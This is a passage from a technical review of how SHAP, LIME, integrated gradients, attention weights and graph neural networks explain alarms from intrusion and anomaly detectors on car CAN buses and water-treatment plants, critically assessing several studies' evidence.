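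The explanations also show why the network is slow to detect forged engine speeds. The forged messages are identical to each other, so the network associates a small Hamming distance between consecutive messages with an attack. But it uses a running average of this distance, which rises at first because the first forged message differs strongly from the genuine one before it. In one recorded sequence, the average rose from 7.2 to 11.4 bits at the first forged message, then fell by about 60% with each identical message, to 4.8, 1.9 and 0.8. The network labelled only the fourth forged message as an attack, so a short burst could end before the network detects it.

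The network recognised another attack, on the vehicle speed, with high accuracy, although its training data contained no examples of that attack. The attack's messages arrive every 3 milliseconds, as in a known attack that makes the car appear to be in neutral, and the SHAP rankings for the two attacks are nearly the same. The network missed all fuzzing attacks on the same car, which resemble nothing in its training data. Whether the network detects a new attack therefore depends on whether the attack behaves like a known one.

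Tian and Wang interpreted the explanations after they knew which attacks the network had missed, which weakens these checks. In a stricter test, researchers would write down the expected failures before recording new attacks.

### Why the explanations failed on unseen cars

SHAP and LIME had hardly anything to explain for the unseen cars. Both need an output that responds to altered inputs, but here it stayed "normal" whatever they changed. In the throttle example, a detector that outputs 0 for all readings would give the pedal, the throttle and the engine speed attributions of 0, however far open the throttle was. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) includes the ability to produce meaningful explanations for all inputs among its criteria for such methods. Results that fail this criterion are degenerate explanations.

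Integrated gradients did return numbers, but they were the same for every file from an unseen car, whichever attack the file contained, and they all changed together when Tian and Wang changed the random seed. This is more dangerous than returning none, because an engineer who saw only one of these rankings would have no reason to doubt it. It is therefore worth checking that the detector's output varies at all before interpreting a ranking.

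An attribution can't explain why a network fails on another car, but other studies have found that such failures are common. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, ran five kinds of detector on seven public datasets, and the detectors' ranking changed from one dataset to the next. A detector that learns rules about which messages occur together had an F1 score of 89% on a Renault Clio and 30% on an Opel Astra, although the recorded attacks on both cars were identical. The difference must therefore come mainly from the cars' normal traffic. CANShield, the autoencoder detector that works on decoded signals, scored 86% on synthetic data and 66% and 27% on two sets of recordings from real cars. These figures are optimistic because the thresholds were chosen to give the best F1 score.

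Koltai and colleagues suspect that detectors use dataset artefacts, such as attacks recorded only while the car was standing still. They did not use explanation methods, so they can't say which artefact each detector used. Fu's thesis gives a concrete example from a third dataset, where a detector relied on the interface that carried a message.

### How far the methods agree

For each attack in CAN-MIRGU, Tian and Wang list the five features that each method ranks highest. The number of features two lists share roughly measures their agreement.

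| Attack | SHAP and integrated gradients | LIME and integrated gradients | SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fuzzing | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Spoofing | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Replay | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

SHAP and integrated gradients agree most, probably because both divide the difference between the detector's outputs for an input and a baseline among the features, while LIME fits a linear model near the input. For fuzzing, an engineer using integrated gradients would conclude that the network relies on message timing, while one using LIME would conclude that it relies on payloads. Some of this disagreement is harmless. When every byte of an attack message is 255, the entropy and the individual bytes carry the same information, so a method can credit any of them.

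To choose between the methods, Tian and Wang applied several criteria from Warnecke and colleagues. They replaced the highest-ranked features one after another and recorded how quickly the network lost confidence in its output. On CAN-MIRGU, integrated gradients clearly did best, and replacing the 15 features it ranked highest reduced the network to random guessing. On the second dataset, all three methods did well and SHAP was slightly ahead. The thesis doesn't state the replacement value. If it was each feature's average, which is zero after the scaling they used, the test would favour integrated gradients, which usually starts from a baseline of zero.

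They measured sparsity by how many attributions lie close to zero, on the grounds that a short list is easier to use. SHAP was slightly sparser than LIME, and integrated gradients was the least sparse. But a short list can still be wrong, as in the throttle example, where the most concentrated attribution assigns 9 of the 9.25 points to the pedal and would mislead a mechanic if the valve had stuck.

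Stability is the share of the ten highest-ranked features that stays the same when the method runs again on the same inputs. Tian and Wang ran each method four times.

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-MIRGU | 0.400 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| can-train-and-test | 0.379 | 0.515 | 1.000 |

Integrated gradients gets a perfect score because it involves no random sampling once the baseline is fixed. A method that always listed the first ten features alphabetically would also score 1.0. The low score for SHAP comes largely from its settings. Tian and Wang used KernelSHAP with only 100 perturbations per message to save time, and it has to estimate several dozen attributions from them. If the network has about 60 inputs, as the list of statistics suggests, two random lists of ten would share 17% on average, so SHAP's 40% is better than chance but too low to trust a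 single run. Tian and Wang describe these settings as giving stable results, but their own figures contradict this.

Their conclusion that SHAP performs best overall is therefore weakly supported. SHAP did best in one removal test by a small margin, but it had the lowest stability and took the longest. Their more practical advice is to use integrated gradients for trends across many messages and LIME for single cases, such as one false alarm. Given the stability figures, though, a single LIME run may list features that the next run leaves out.

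A newer study of ordinary computer networks, *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026), suggests that none of these scores is a fixed property of a method. It compared the usual versions of several methods with versions that keep altered inputs within the rules of the network protocol. In the latter, for example, a minimum can't exceed a mean, and a flag that exists in only one protocol can't appear in another.

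In 6 of 12 tests, standard LIME gave the same top features on every run, a perfect score of 1.0. With rule-abiding inputs, its average on those six tests fell to 0.575. SHAP scored 1.0 with both kinds of input, unlike in the Chalmers thesis, because these versions were deterministic. The rules also changed which method appeared most faithful. For neural networks, integrated gradients ranked second with standard inputs and third with rule-abiding ones. LIME's average correlation with the effect of replacing features fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

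The same problem can arise with the inputs in the Chalmers thesis. LIME can change a payload byte but leave the payload entropy unchanged, or raise the message count for the last 2 milliseconds above the count for the last 10. No real traffic can produce these combinations. Protocol-aware versions of the methods for CAN statistics would need a list of rules that exclude such combinations, and the feature definitions already imply those rules.

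### Explaining the autoencoder's alarms

Tian and Wang trained their autoencoder only on normal CAN-MIRGU traffic. They ranked its features by the p-values of their reconstruction errors, smallest first. The AUC was close to 0.9. The lowest alarm threshold they tried worked best, so an even lower one might have balanced missed attacks and false alarms better, though with more false alarms.

The table compares the classifier's top feature with the feature that was most often among the autoencoder's five most unusual ones. The percentages give the share of attack messages for which the latter feature was among those five.

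| Attack | Classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Payload entropy | Time between messages on the whole bus (94.7%) |
| Fuzzing | Time between messages with the same ID, or payload entropy according to LIME | Payload entropy (61.9%) |
| Spoofing | Number of messages with the same ID | Time between messages on the whole bus (93.4%) |
| Replay | Number of messages with the same ID | Time between messages on the whole bus (99.5%) |

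Both detectors processed the same flooding messages, but the autoencoder's explanation is closer to how the attack works. The classifier learned whatever best separated flooding from the other classes, and constant payloads did this well. The autoencoder only compares traffic with normal driving, and a flood disturbs the timing of the whole bus.

Payload entropy was also among the autoencoder's five most unusual features in 73% of the flooding messages. Tian and Wang suspect a shortcut here as well, but the autoencoder saw no attacks in training, so it can't have learned a peculiarity of the attack recordings. The entropy really was abnormal, and the ranking shows a flaw in the test rather than the detector, because these floods would be easier to detect than floods with varied payloads.

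For spoofing and replay attacks, the timing of the whole bus ranked high, although they had expected the attacked ID's timing to stand out instead. This is probably because the same few inputs describe the timing of every ID. Some IDs repeat much faster than others, so these inputs often have large values and errors even in normal traffic, while the timing of the whole bus is steadier. The ranking would give little help to a mechanic who needs to identify the attacked ID, even though the detector caught about 88% of these attacks.

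Tian and Wang also tested whether p-values can sort the autoencoder's alarms by type of attack. They represented each message as a list of surprisals, $-\log p_i$, one per feature, and used a clustering algorithm to group messages with similar lists. The groups matched the true attack types better than those made from the raw inputs. The best adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.43 for surprisals and similar measures and 0.34 for the inputs.

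The version analysed in detail had four groups, but they don't correspond to the four attack types. One holds 72% of the flooding messages and nothing else, and one holds 71% of the fuzzing messages with few others. A third mixes flooding and fuzzing. The fourth contains 99% of the replay messages and 88% of the spoofing messages. The settings were also chosen using the true labels, which an analyst facing new alarms would not have. The method could still save work, because an analyst who identifies one flooding message could apply the label to its whole group.

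### Training a network to avoid a shortcut

Once an explanation has exposed a shortcut, developers can record better data or remove the input. They can also retrain the network with a penalty for using it. Tian and Wang tried the last option with a method called Right for the Right Reasons, which adds a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_j A_j \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 .$$

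$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual loss for wrong labels, $z$ is the network's raw output for the class in question, and $A_j$ is 1 for each feature the network should not use and 0 for the others. The sum grows when small changes in an unwanted feature alter the output. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On CAN-MIRGU, Tian and Wang penalised the network for relying on any features other than message counts and timing to recognise flooding. The share of penalised features among the ten highest SHAP values fell from 21% to 12%, and validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. When they measured importance by plain gradients, which the penalty acts on directly, the share stayed at about 53%. They attribute this to noise in the gradients. The penalty may also have shrunk all gradients together, which would leave the share unchanged. They did not test this network on floods with other payloads,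 so the lower SHAP share is the only sign of improvement.

They did run such a test, using a file from the second dataset that contains 157,652 flooding messages with nonzero payloads. The original network missed all of them. After retraining with a penalty on payload features, it detected every one, and the F1 score rose from 0 to 0.616. But it also flagged 21% of the 943,319 normal messages, so more than half of its alarms were false. On the known car, the share of attack messages it detected fell from 94% to 88%.

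This result doesn't prove that the payload shortcut caused the original failure. The file comes from an unseen car, and the original network missed every attack on unseen cars. On the known car, it caught most floods with changed payloads, and the explanations ranked message counts first. The penalty may have helped by making the network more sensitive to message counts in general, which would also explain the false alarms. A file with changed payloads from the known car would separate the two effects.

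Tian and Wang also rewarded the CAN-MIRGU network for concentrating its attributions on few features. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, a statistic for inequality that is unrelated to the impurity used in decision trees. For $n$ attributions $\phi_i$, made non-negative and sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i-n-1)\,\phi_i}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i} .$$

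The score is 0 when all features count equally and approaches 1 when a single feature accounts for everything. Retraining raised it from 0.49 to 0.90 for flooding, from 0.46 to 0.82 for spoofing and from 0.51 to 0.88 for replay, with no loss of accuracy. The score for fuzzing barely changed.

The reward doesn't depend on which features remain, so it could strengthen a shortcut as easily as remove one. For the throttle alarm, a baseline of 3 gives an attribution that ranks the pedal first and has a coefficient of 0.65, while a baseline of 0 gives one that ranks the throttle first and has a coefficient of 0.54. Training that rewards a higher coefficient would favour the pedal, even in a car with a stuck valve. The retrained network's explanations are shorter, but nobody has tested whether it detects changed attacks better.

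## Attention weights

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all need extra calculations after an alarm. Many neural detectors use attention, a step that mixes several inputs in proportions the network recalculates for each window. These proportions, called attention weights, look like an explanation, and an engineer can read them after a single run of the detector, whereas KernelSHAP may need 200,000 runs for one alarm. However, the weights describe how the network mixed its inputs, which may not be why the score rose.

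### How attention works

Suppose a network forecasts the engine speed from the pedal and the throttle. It represents each signal as a list of numbers and multiplies these lists by learned matrices to get three kinds of new list. The query $q$ comes from the signal it wants to forecast, here the engine speed. Each input $j$ has a key $k_j$, which the network compares with the query, and a value $v_j$, which holds the content that goes into the forecast. With lists of length $d$, the weights $\alpha_j$ and the mixture $h$ are

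$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad h = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j .$$

The formula for the weights is the softmax function. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. Dividing the products by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps them from growing with the length of the lists. If the lists have four numbers each and the products $q \cdot k_j$ are 4.4 for the pedal and 0 for the throttle, dividing by 2 gives 2.2 and 0. The exponentials are 9.03 and 1, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Later layers turn the mixture $h$ into a forecast.

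Detectors apply attention over time steps, over signals, or both. With attention over time steps, each moment in the window takes in information from other moments, and a high weight might link the engine speed now to the throttle half a second ago. Attention over signals combines information across signals instead, and would produce a table of 11,449 weights for the 107 signals of X-CANIDS. Most networks also run several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and stack them in layers. An engineer has to pick a layer and average the heads to get one picture, usually a heatmap or a graph with thicker lines for higher weights.

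Softmax also makes all attention weights positive, so they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the output. The weights add up to 1 even when none of the inputs is relevant.

### Equal accuracy, different weights

Suppose, for simplicity, that the forecast of engine speed is a weighted average of the pedal and throttle readings. In normal driving, the two readings are nearly equal, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives nearly the same forecast. Training can therefore end with most of the weight on either signal.

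| Forecaster | Pedal weight | Throttle weight | Forecast when both are at 3 | Forecast at the alarm | Error at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal-based | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Evenly weighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Throttle-based | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

No test on normal recordings can distinguish these forecasters. With an alarm threshold of 1, however, the pedal-based forecaster raises an alarm and the throttle-based one doesn't. Their weight maps are mirror images.

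A high attention weight means the model relied on an input, whether or not that input was faulty. When the throttle valve sticks open, the pedal-based forecaster gives a weight of 0.9 to the pedal sensor, which is working correctly. The throttle-based forecaster gives the faulty throttle a high weight only because it always does, and it misses the fault.

An attention weight isn't a signal's share of the forecast. In the pedal-based forecaster, the pedal contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the throttle contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the whole forecast comes from the throttle, despite its low weight. The pedal matters because it kept the forecast low, which the weight alone doesn't show.

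### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers had often shown attention weights by highlighting words in a text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on tasks such as classifying film reviews, sorting news articles and recognising diagnoses in hospital notes. They mainly studied networks with a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions before the attention step, so each word's representation also contains information about the words around it.

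Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the change in the output after deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In recurrent networks, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. A simpler encoder, which processes each word separately, reached about 0.65 on both tasks. Weights are thus a better guide to importance when each one belongs to a single input. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are also imperfect measures, but these two agreed with each other much better than either did with the recurrent networks' weights.

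They then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. Shuffling the weights among the words often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered ones emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. The hospital notes on diabetes were an exception. When the network had recognised diabetes, changing the weights changed its output, probably because a few words in the notes are enough to decide the diagnosis.

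Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights can't be set freely, because a trained component of the network calculates them. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another set of weights doesn't make the original set a false explanation, since a decision can have more than one adequate explanation.

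Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they trained networks with equal weights for all words. This lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on the news and hockey tasks, so the learned weights can't explain much there. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the original network with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary when nobody deliberately alters them. The weights already varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights of Jain and Wallace less remarkable for those patients.

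Another test transferred the weights to a much simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should help this model too.

| Source of the simple model's weights | F1 score, diabetes notes | F1 score, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
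| Taken from a network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network $a$ to imitate the outputs $\hat{y}$ of the original network $b$ with different weights $\alpha$. For each text, they minimised

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) ,$$

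where TVD measures the difference between the outputs, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in weights counts. The second network matched the original's F1 score on film reviews with clearly different weights, although the difference was smaller than in the searches by Jain and Wallace. Its weights were poor guides for the simple model in three of four tasks. In the fourth, a classification of anaemia, they were as good as the original ones.

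The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, and they accept that alternative weights are a reason not to treat attention as the only faithful explanation. Their main objection is that the alternative weights were artificial, but this doesn't apply to the throttle example, where ordinary training could produce either the pedal-based or the throttle-based forecaster.

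How easily attention weights can change without affecting the output also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train networks with different weights for answering questions about a text and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attempt probably failed because these tasks depend on finding particular words.

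*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, concludes that different attention weights can produce the same model output, and lists two methods that have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's table of weights with an identity matrix, because each signal also keeps a copy of itself, and then multiplies the results across layers. For one layer of the pedal-based forecaster, it gives the engine speed 0.5, the pedal 0.45 and the throttle 0.05. The pedal still ranks far above the throttle because rollout ignores the readings. Relevance propagation instead divides the output among the inputs, working backwards through the attention steps and the layers between them and keeping the total the same at every layer.

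### Tests on time series

Models that forecast sensor data do not always need attention. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, replaced the attention weights in two transformers with zeros, equal weights, weights that let each part of the input use only itself, or learned weights that stay the same for every input. On most datasets the error hardly changed, and on some it fell. On recordings of electricity use and road traffic, zeros did slightly worse, but equal weights and fixed learned weights did as well as attention. Disturbing the attention of a trained network also did little harm, while similar disturbances to its other layers greatly increased the error.

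Liang and colleagues then made artificial data in which they knew which inputs mattered. Each cycle of a sine wave contained a triangular pulse whose height depended on the pulse before it. A good forecaster should therefore give the latest pulse a high weight. In the example they show, the trained transformer gave it a weight of almost zero and had not learned the rule that links the pulses. An engineer reading that attention map would look in the wrong part of the window.

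These results concern forecasts of ordinary data, where many inputs carry the same information. Attention weights that make no difference to these forecasts can still determine whether a detector raises an alarm. The three forecasters in the throttle table are equally good in normal driving, but their errors at the alarm are 3.2, 2.0 and 0.8. A vehicle detector that forecasts normal driving just as well without attention may therefore still depend on the weights for some of its alarms.

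*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) reports better results for a model that forecasts patients' vital signs and laboratory values. The model uses only the latest reading of each variable, its recent slope and the time since the last measurement, so each weight belongs to one variable. Joshi and Hauskrecht tested the weights by setting the three highest to zero for each forecast, rescaling the rest to add up to 1, and measuring the error again. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, a large increase given that the error was below 0.01 for most of the variables they list. For blood oxygen saturation, it rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996. Removing the three lowest weights instead changed the average error by about 0.00001.

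This is good evidence that the model uses the variables with high weights. The comparison with the lowest weights is less informative, because removing a weight close to zero barely changes a weighted average in any model. Removing three randomly chosen variables would have been a stricter comparison. In one forecast of a kidney value, its own previous reading had a weight of 0.84, so removing a variable's own history probably causes part of the damage to the forecasts.

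Joshi and Hauskrecht also list the eight variables with the highest weights in each of two forecasts. They give a medical reason for all eight in one forecast and for seven in the other. These reasons make the weights plausible, but only the removal test gives evidence of whether the weights are faithful.

The test needs more care for networks that pass information along the links of a graph, because deleting a link produces a graph unlike any in the training data. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) therefore describes a test that keeps the link and sets its attention score to zero before the softmax. The paper compares several ways of scoring each link's importance, including random scores and a plain average of the attention weights over layers and heads. Because the exponential of 0 is 1, setting a negative attention score to zero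 increases the link's weight, so the change weakens only links with positive scores.

### An attention graph for industrial control data

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to explain causal links between sensors. Its main test uses the SWaT recordings from a water treatment plant, which include 41 attacks.

The network first applies attention over the time steps of each sensor and condenses the result into 128 numbers. It then applies attention over the sensors. The weights are

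$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}\,T} + S\right) ,$$

where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of all sensors and $T$ is a learned number that makes the weights more or less concentrated. The matrix $S$ adds a bonus for pairs of sensors that have behaved alike in the current window, and for pairs that a person has marked as connected. The network keeps the six strongest links per sensor and rebuilds each sensor's readings from the mixture. It learns only from normal operation, and an alarm follows when the average error jumps by more than almost any jump in normal data.

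The software flags the three sensors with the largest reconstruction errors as suspects, without using attention. It then draws the strongest attention links that begin or end at those sensors. The explanation is therefore a list like those in X-CANIDS, plus a graph of the inputs the network combined.

The detector raised alarms for 20 of the 41 attacks, with its threshold set for about one false alarm per thousand windows. In 15 cases, the named sensors included a part that was under attack or directly affected. Koistinen and colleagues compared each graph with the plant's documentation and published maps of its causal relations, and counted 12 graphs as correct. A version that works on network traffic raised alarms for 22 attacks, with 15 correct detections and 14 correct graphs.

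In one successful case, an attacker falsified the readings of a pressure sensor in the plant's filter stage. The graph linked this sensor to a flow meter at the far end of the plant, which fits earlier findings that such an attack disturbs pumps there. But the alarm came about 14 minutes after the attack began, when its effects had spread.

The criteria for a correct graph are generous. In another attack, an attacker turned on pump P102, and the software listed a flow meter and two valves but not the pump. The graph still counted as correct because the pump was one of five parts to which the flow meter had strong links. A graph counts as partly correct if it has the right link in the wrong direction, skips an intermediate part, or shows only the right region of the plant. The totals are also unclear. According to the text, they include partly correct graphs. The reported total for the sensor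 version is 12, but the assessments of single attacks rate at least 13 of its graphs as correct or partly correct, about half of them only partly.

This evidence shows that many of the links are plausible but not that they are causal. The people who judged the graphs knew which part was under attack, and the links were not compared with random links or simple correlations. The matrix $S$ also contains links that Koistinen and colleagues took from the plant's description, with all parts of the same stage connected to each other, so some agreement with the documentation is built in. They found that without these prior links, the graph often connected pumps and valves that behave alike but have no physical connection.

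An attention link also does not have to point from cause to effect. If a network reconstructs the pedal reading from the throttle and the engine speed, its strongest link may run from throttle to pedal, although the pedal controls the throttle. The attacks in SWaT could allow a stricter test because each one forces a change on a known part. Researchers could derive the graph from normal data alone, predict which sensors an attack on a given part should disturb, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

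The graphs were more useful for exposing a bad detector. A version that used only basic traffic statistics raised alarms during nine attacks, but it identified the wrong controllers every time and the links in its graphs made no sense. Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it had detected these attacks by chance, which the number of detections alone would not have shown.

### Watching the weights change

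Since a weight can be high in normal operation too, its change during a fault may be more informative. Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, call attention as explanation a debated topic, but consider changes in the weights a useful signal. They train a forecaster on normal data, then continue its training on data from the faulty period. The links with the largest average change in weight,

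$$\Delta\alpha_{ij} = \left|\bar\alpha_{ij}^{\text{fault}} - \bar\alpha_{ij}^{\text{normal}}\right| ,$$

rank the possible diagnoses. The method needs a fault that lasts long enough to train on, so it suits a workshop better than a moving car.

In a simulated chemical plant, one fault was a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling system, similar to a stuck throttle. The link from cooling water flow to reactor temperature changed most, by 0.34, and the next links changed by 0.15. This diagnosis is correct and specific. However, Ozgunay and colleagues present only three such cases and leave open how much the results vary between training runs, a question Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed with eight seeds.

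One of the three cases is an attack on SWaT that kept the valve MV303 closed, and Koistinen and colleagues analysed the same attack. Their software identified the valve, with strong links to another valve and from a pressure sensor. Ozgunay and colleagues' method ranked a link from a feed pump to that pressure sensor first, and none of its top three diagnoses includes the valve. Both teams describe their result as consistent with the physics of the plant. When most parts of a system affect each other, a reader can find a plausible explanation for many different graphs.

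Ozgunay and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that only the relations between the measured quantities have changed. For the throttle alarm, this rules out a false pedal signal. Even with a stuck valve, the absolute change in the weights can be ambiguous. If the pedal-based forecaster continues training on the faulty data, the throttle's weight rises from 0.1 to almost 1 and the pedal's falls from 0.9 to almost 0. Because the weights must sum to 1, both change by about 0.9, and the method can't distinguish the relation that broke from the one that replaced it. Keeping the sign of the change would at least show that the pedal lost its influence.

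### Attention maps in vehicle detectors

*Take Package as Language* (Huang, 2024) presents attention maps for NIDS-GPT, a language model that detects attacks in ordinary network traffic and in car-hacking recordings. The model treats every digit in a message as a separate word and the label, such as "normal", as the last word. It reached 100% accuracy even when attacks were extremely rare in the data. The attention weights in the step that predicts the label show which digits the model drew on, but an engineer would have to sum them over several digits to get the weight of a whole field. In the later layers, each digit's representation also contains information from the digits before it. Jain and Wallace suspected that the same kind of mixing caused the poor results for recurrent encoders.

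Huang calls the maps a preliminary exploration and doesn't test how removing the digits with the highest weights affects the model. That test would be especially useful here because perfect accuracy on car-hacking recordings may come from a shortcut.

Other vehicle detectors contain attention but rely mainly on other methods for explanation. CANGuard has an attention layer and a heatmap of its weights, but Sajib and colleagues explain its decisions with SHAP. The layer raises accuracy only from 99.86% to 99.89%, and by Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion, weights that add so little are a weak basis for an explanation. TeVAE catches clearly fewer faults without its attention layer, but Correia and colleagues still identify the root cause by surprisal. None of the three detectors comes with a test of whether its attention weights are faithful.

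The tests from language processing would transfer to cars with little extra work. Developers could retrain a detector with several random seeds and compare the attention maps for the same alarm, which would show that training is equally likely to produce a pedal-based or a throttle-based forecaster. They could also remove the signal with the highest weight, but they would have to do this on alarms, because in normal driving removing either signal leaves the engine speed forecast unchanged. At the throttle alarm, removing the pedal from the pedal-based forecaster raises the forecast from 0.3 to 3 and cuts the error from 3.2 to 0.5, while removing the throttle raises the error to 3.5. That would confirm that the pedal's high weight caused this detector's alarm, whether the pedal signal is false or the valve has stuck.

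## Graph models of sensor relationships

A network that applies attention to every pair of signals produces too many weights for an engineer to read. Graph neural networks reduce this number by treating the signals as nodes in a sensor graph, where each node receives information only along its links. If a link stands for a real relation, such as the one between pedal and throttle, a few links could show which relation broke. Whether the links stand for real relations depends on where they come from.

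### Message passing as averaging

Each node starts with a list of numbers $h_i$ that describes the recent readings of its signal. A step called message passing replaces this list with a mixture of itself and the lists of the node's neighbours, the nodes linked to it. In a simple version, the mixture is an average:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Bigl(W\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|+1}\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} h_j\Bigr) .$$

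$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $W$ is a learned matrix that all nodes share, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Each repetition carries information one link further.

In the throttle example, suppose the graph links the pedal to the throttle and the throttle to the engine speed. Without $W$ and $\sigma$, two steps give the following values.

| Signal | Reading | After one step | After two steps |
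|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal | 0 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| Throttle | 3 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| Engine speed | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.71 |

After two steps, the engine speed has influenced the pedal's value, although they are not directly linked. The values have also moved closer together, so message passing can cause smearing too. Many networks therefore add each node's own earlier values back after every step, or learn a separate weight for each neighbour.

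Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026), in *Phantom of the Masquerade*, use message IDs instead of signals as nodes, and link IDs that follow one another on the CAN bus. Each node holds the mean and standard deviation of the signals in its messages. After two message-passing steps, the network averages the nodes' values into one list and uses it to label the window as normal or as a masquerade attack. On recordings from a real car, the AUC was 0.999 for false wheel speeds and 0.831 for a false coolant temperature.

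The final average discards the information about which ID stood out, so the alarm doesn't identify the attacked message. Identifying it would be hard in the coolant attack, because the message appears only ten times a second and 78% of the shortest attack windows, about 21 milliseconds long, don't contain it. If the detector flags one of those windows, it must be reacting to something else. That could be a peculiarity of the recording, because the training and test windows come from earlier and later parts of the same attack.

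Some detectors for cars also represent signals as graph nodes. According to Ameen and colleagues, the detector in *Signal-relationship-aware explainable intrusion detection in controller area networks using graph transformers* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers payloads to recover signals and links those that depend on each other.

### The Graph Deviation Network

Much of the work on sensor graphs builds on the Graph Deviation Network (GDN). *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) tested GDN on data from two water plants. GDN learns only from normal operation and does not need a predefined graph.

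Each sensor $i$ gets an embedding $v_i$, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training. Sensors that behave alike tend to end up with embeddings that point in similar directions. The network measures this with the cosine similarity,

$$e_{ji} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert} ,$$

which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Each sensor keeps the $k$ sensors with the highest similarity as its neighbours. An engineer who knows the system can rule out some pairs beforehand.

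The network then forecasts each sensor's next reading from its own last few readings and those of its neighbours, using attention to weight them. Like X-CANIDS, GDN scales each forecast error by the sensor's usual errors:

$$a_i(t) = \frac{|x_i(t)-\hat{x}_i(t)| - \tilde\mu_i}{\tilde\sigma_i} .$$

Here $\tilde\mu_i$ is the median of the sensor's errors over time and $\tilde\sigma_i$ is their interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. A few extreme errors barely change either number. The anomaly score is the largest $a_i$ of any sensor, smoothed over time. The detector raises an alarm when this score exceeds the highest score on a normal validation recording.

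Deng and Hooi explain an anomaly by showing the sensor with the largest normalised error, a plot of its forecast and actual readings, and its neighbours with the attention weights on the links to them. The top-ranked sensor is faithful to the score, as in X-CANIDS, apart from the smoothing. The attention weights are less certain to be faithful, for the reasons raised in the debate about attention. The list of neighbours may also be incomplete. In the published equations, the last layers of the network receive the results for all sensors together, so a sensor's forecast can depend on sensors that have no link to it.

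On SWaT, GDN had an F1 score of 0.81, and the best of seven other methods had 0.77. On WADI, a water distribution system with 127 sensors and actuators, the scores were 0.57 and 0.37. Linking every sensor to every other lowered GDN's scores only to 0.78 and 0.51, so the learned graph helps detection a little. Replacing the attention weights with equal weights lowered the scores more, to 0.68 and 0.48. The learned graph isn't very sparse, since each sensor had 15 neighbours on SWaT and 30 on WADI.

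### When the top-ranked sensor is healthy

Deng and Hooi describe an attack on WADI in which the attacker falsified a flow sensor's readings but kept them within the normal range. GDN ranked the status of the valve that controls this flow as the most anomalous signal. The network had learned that flow and valve status rise together, so when the false flow reading rose, it forecast that the valve would open. The valve stayed as it was, so the forecast error was large even though the valve was healthy. The falsified sensor was among the valve signal's neighbours with the highest weights.

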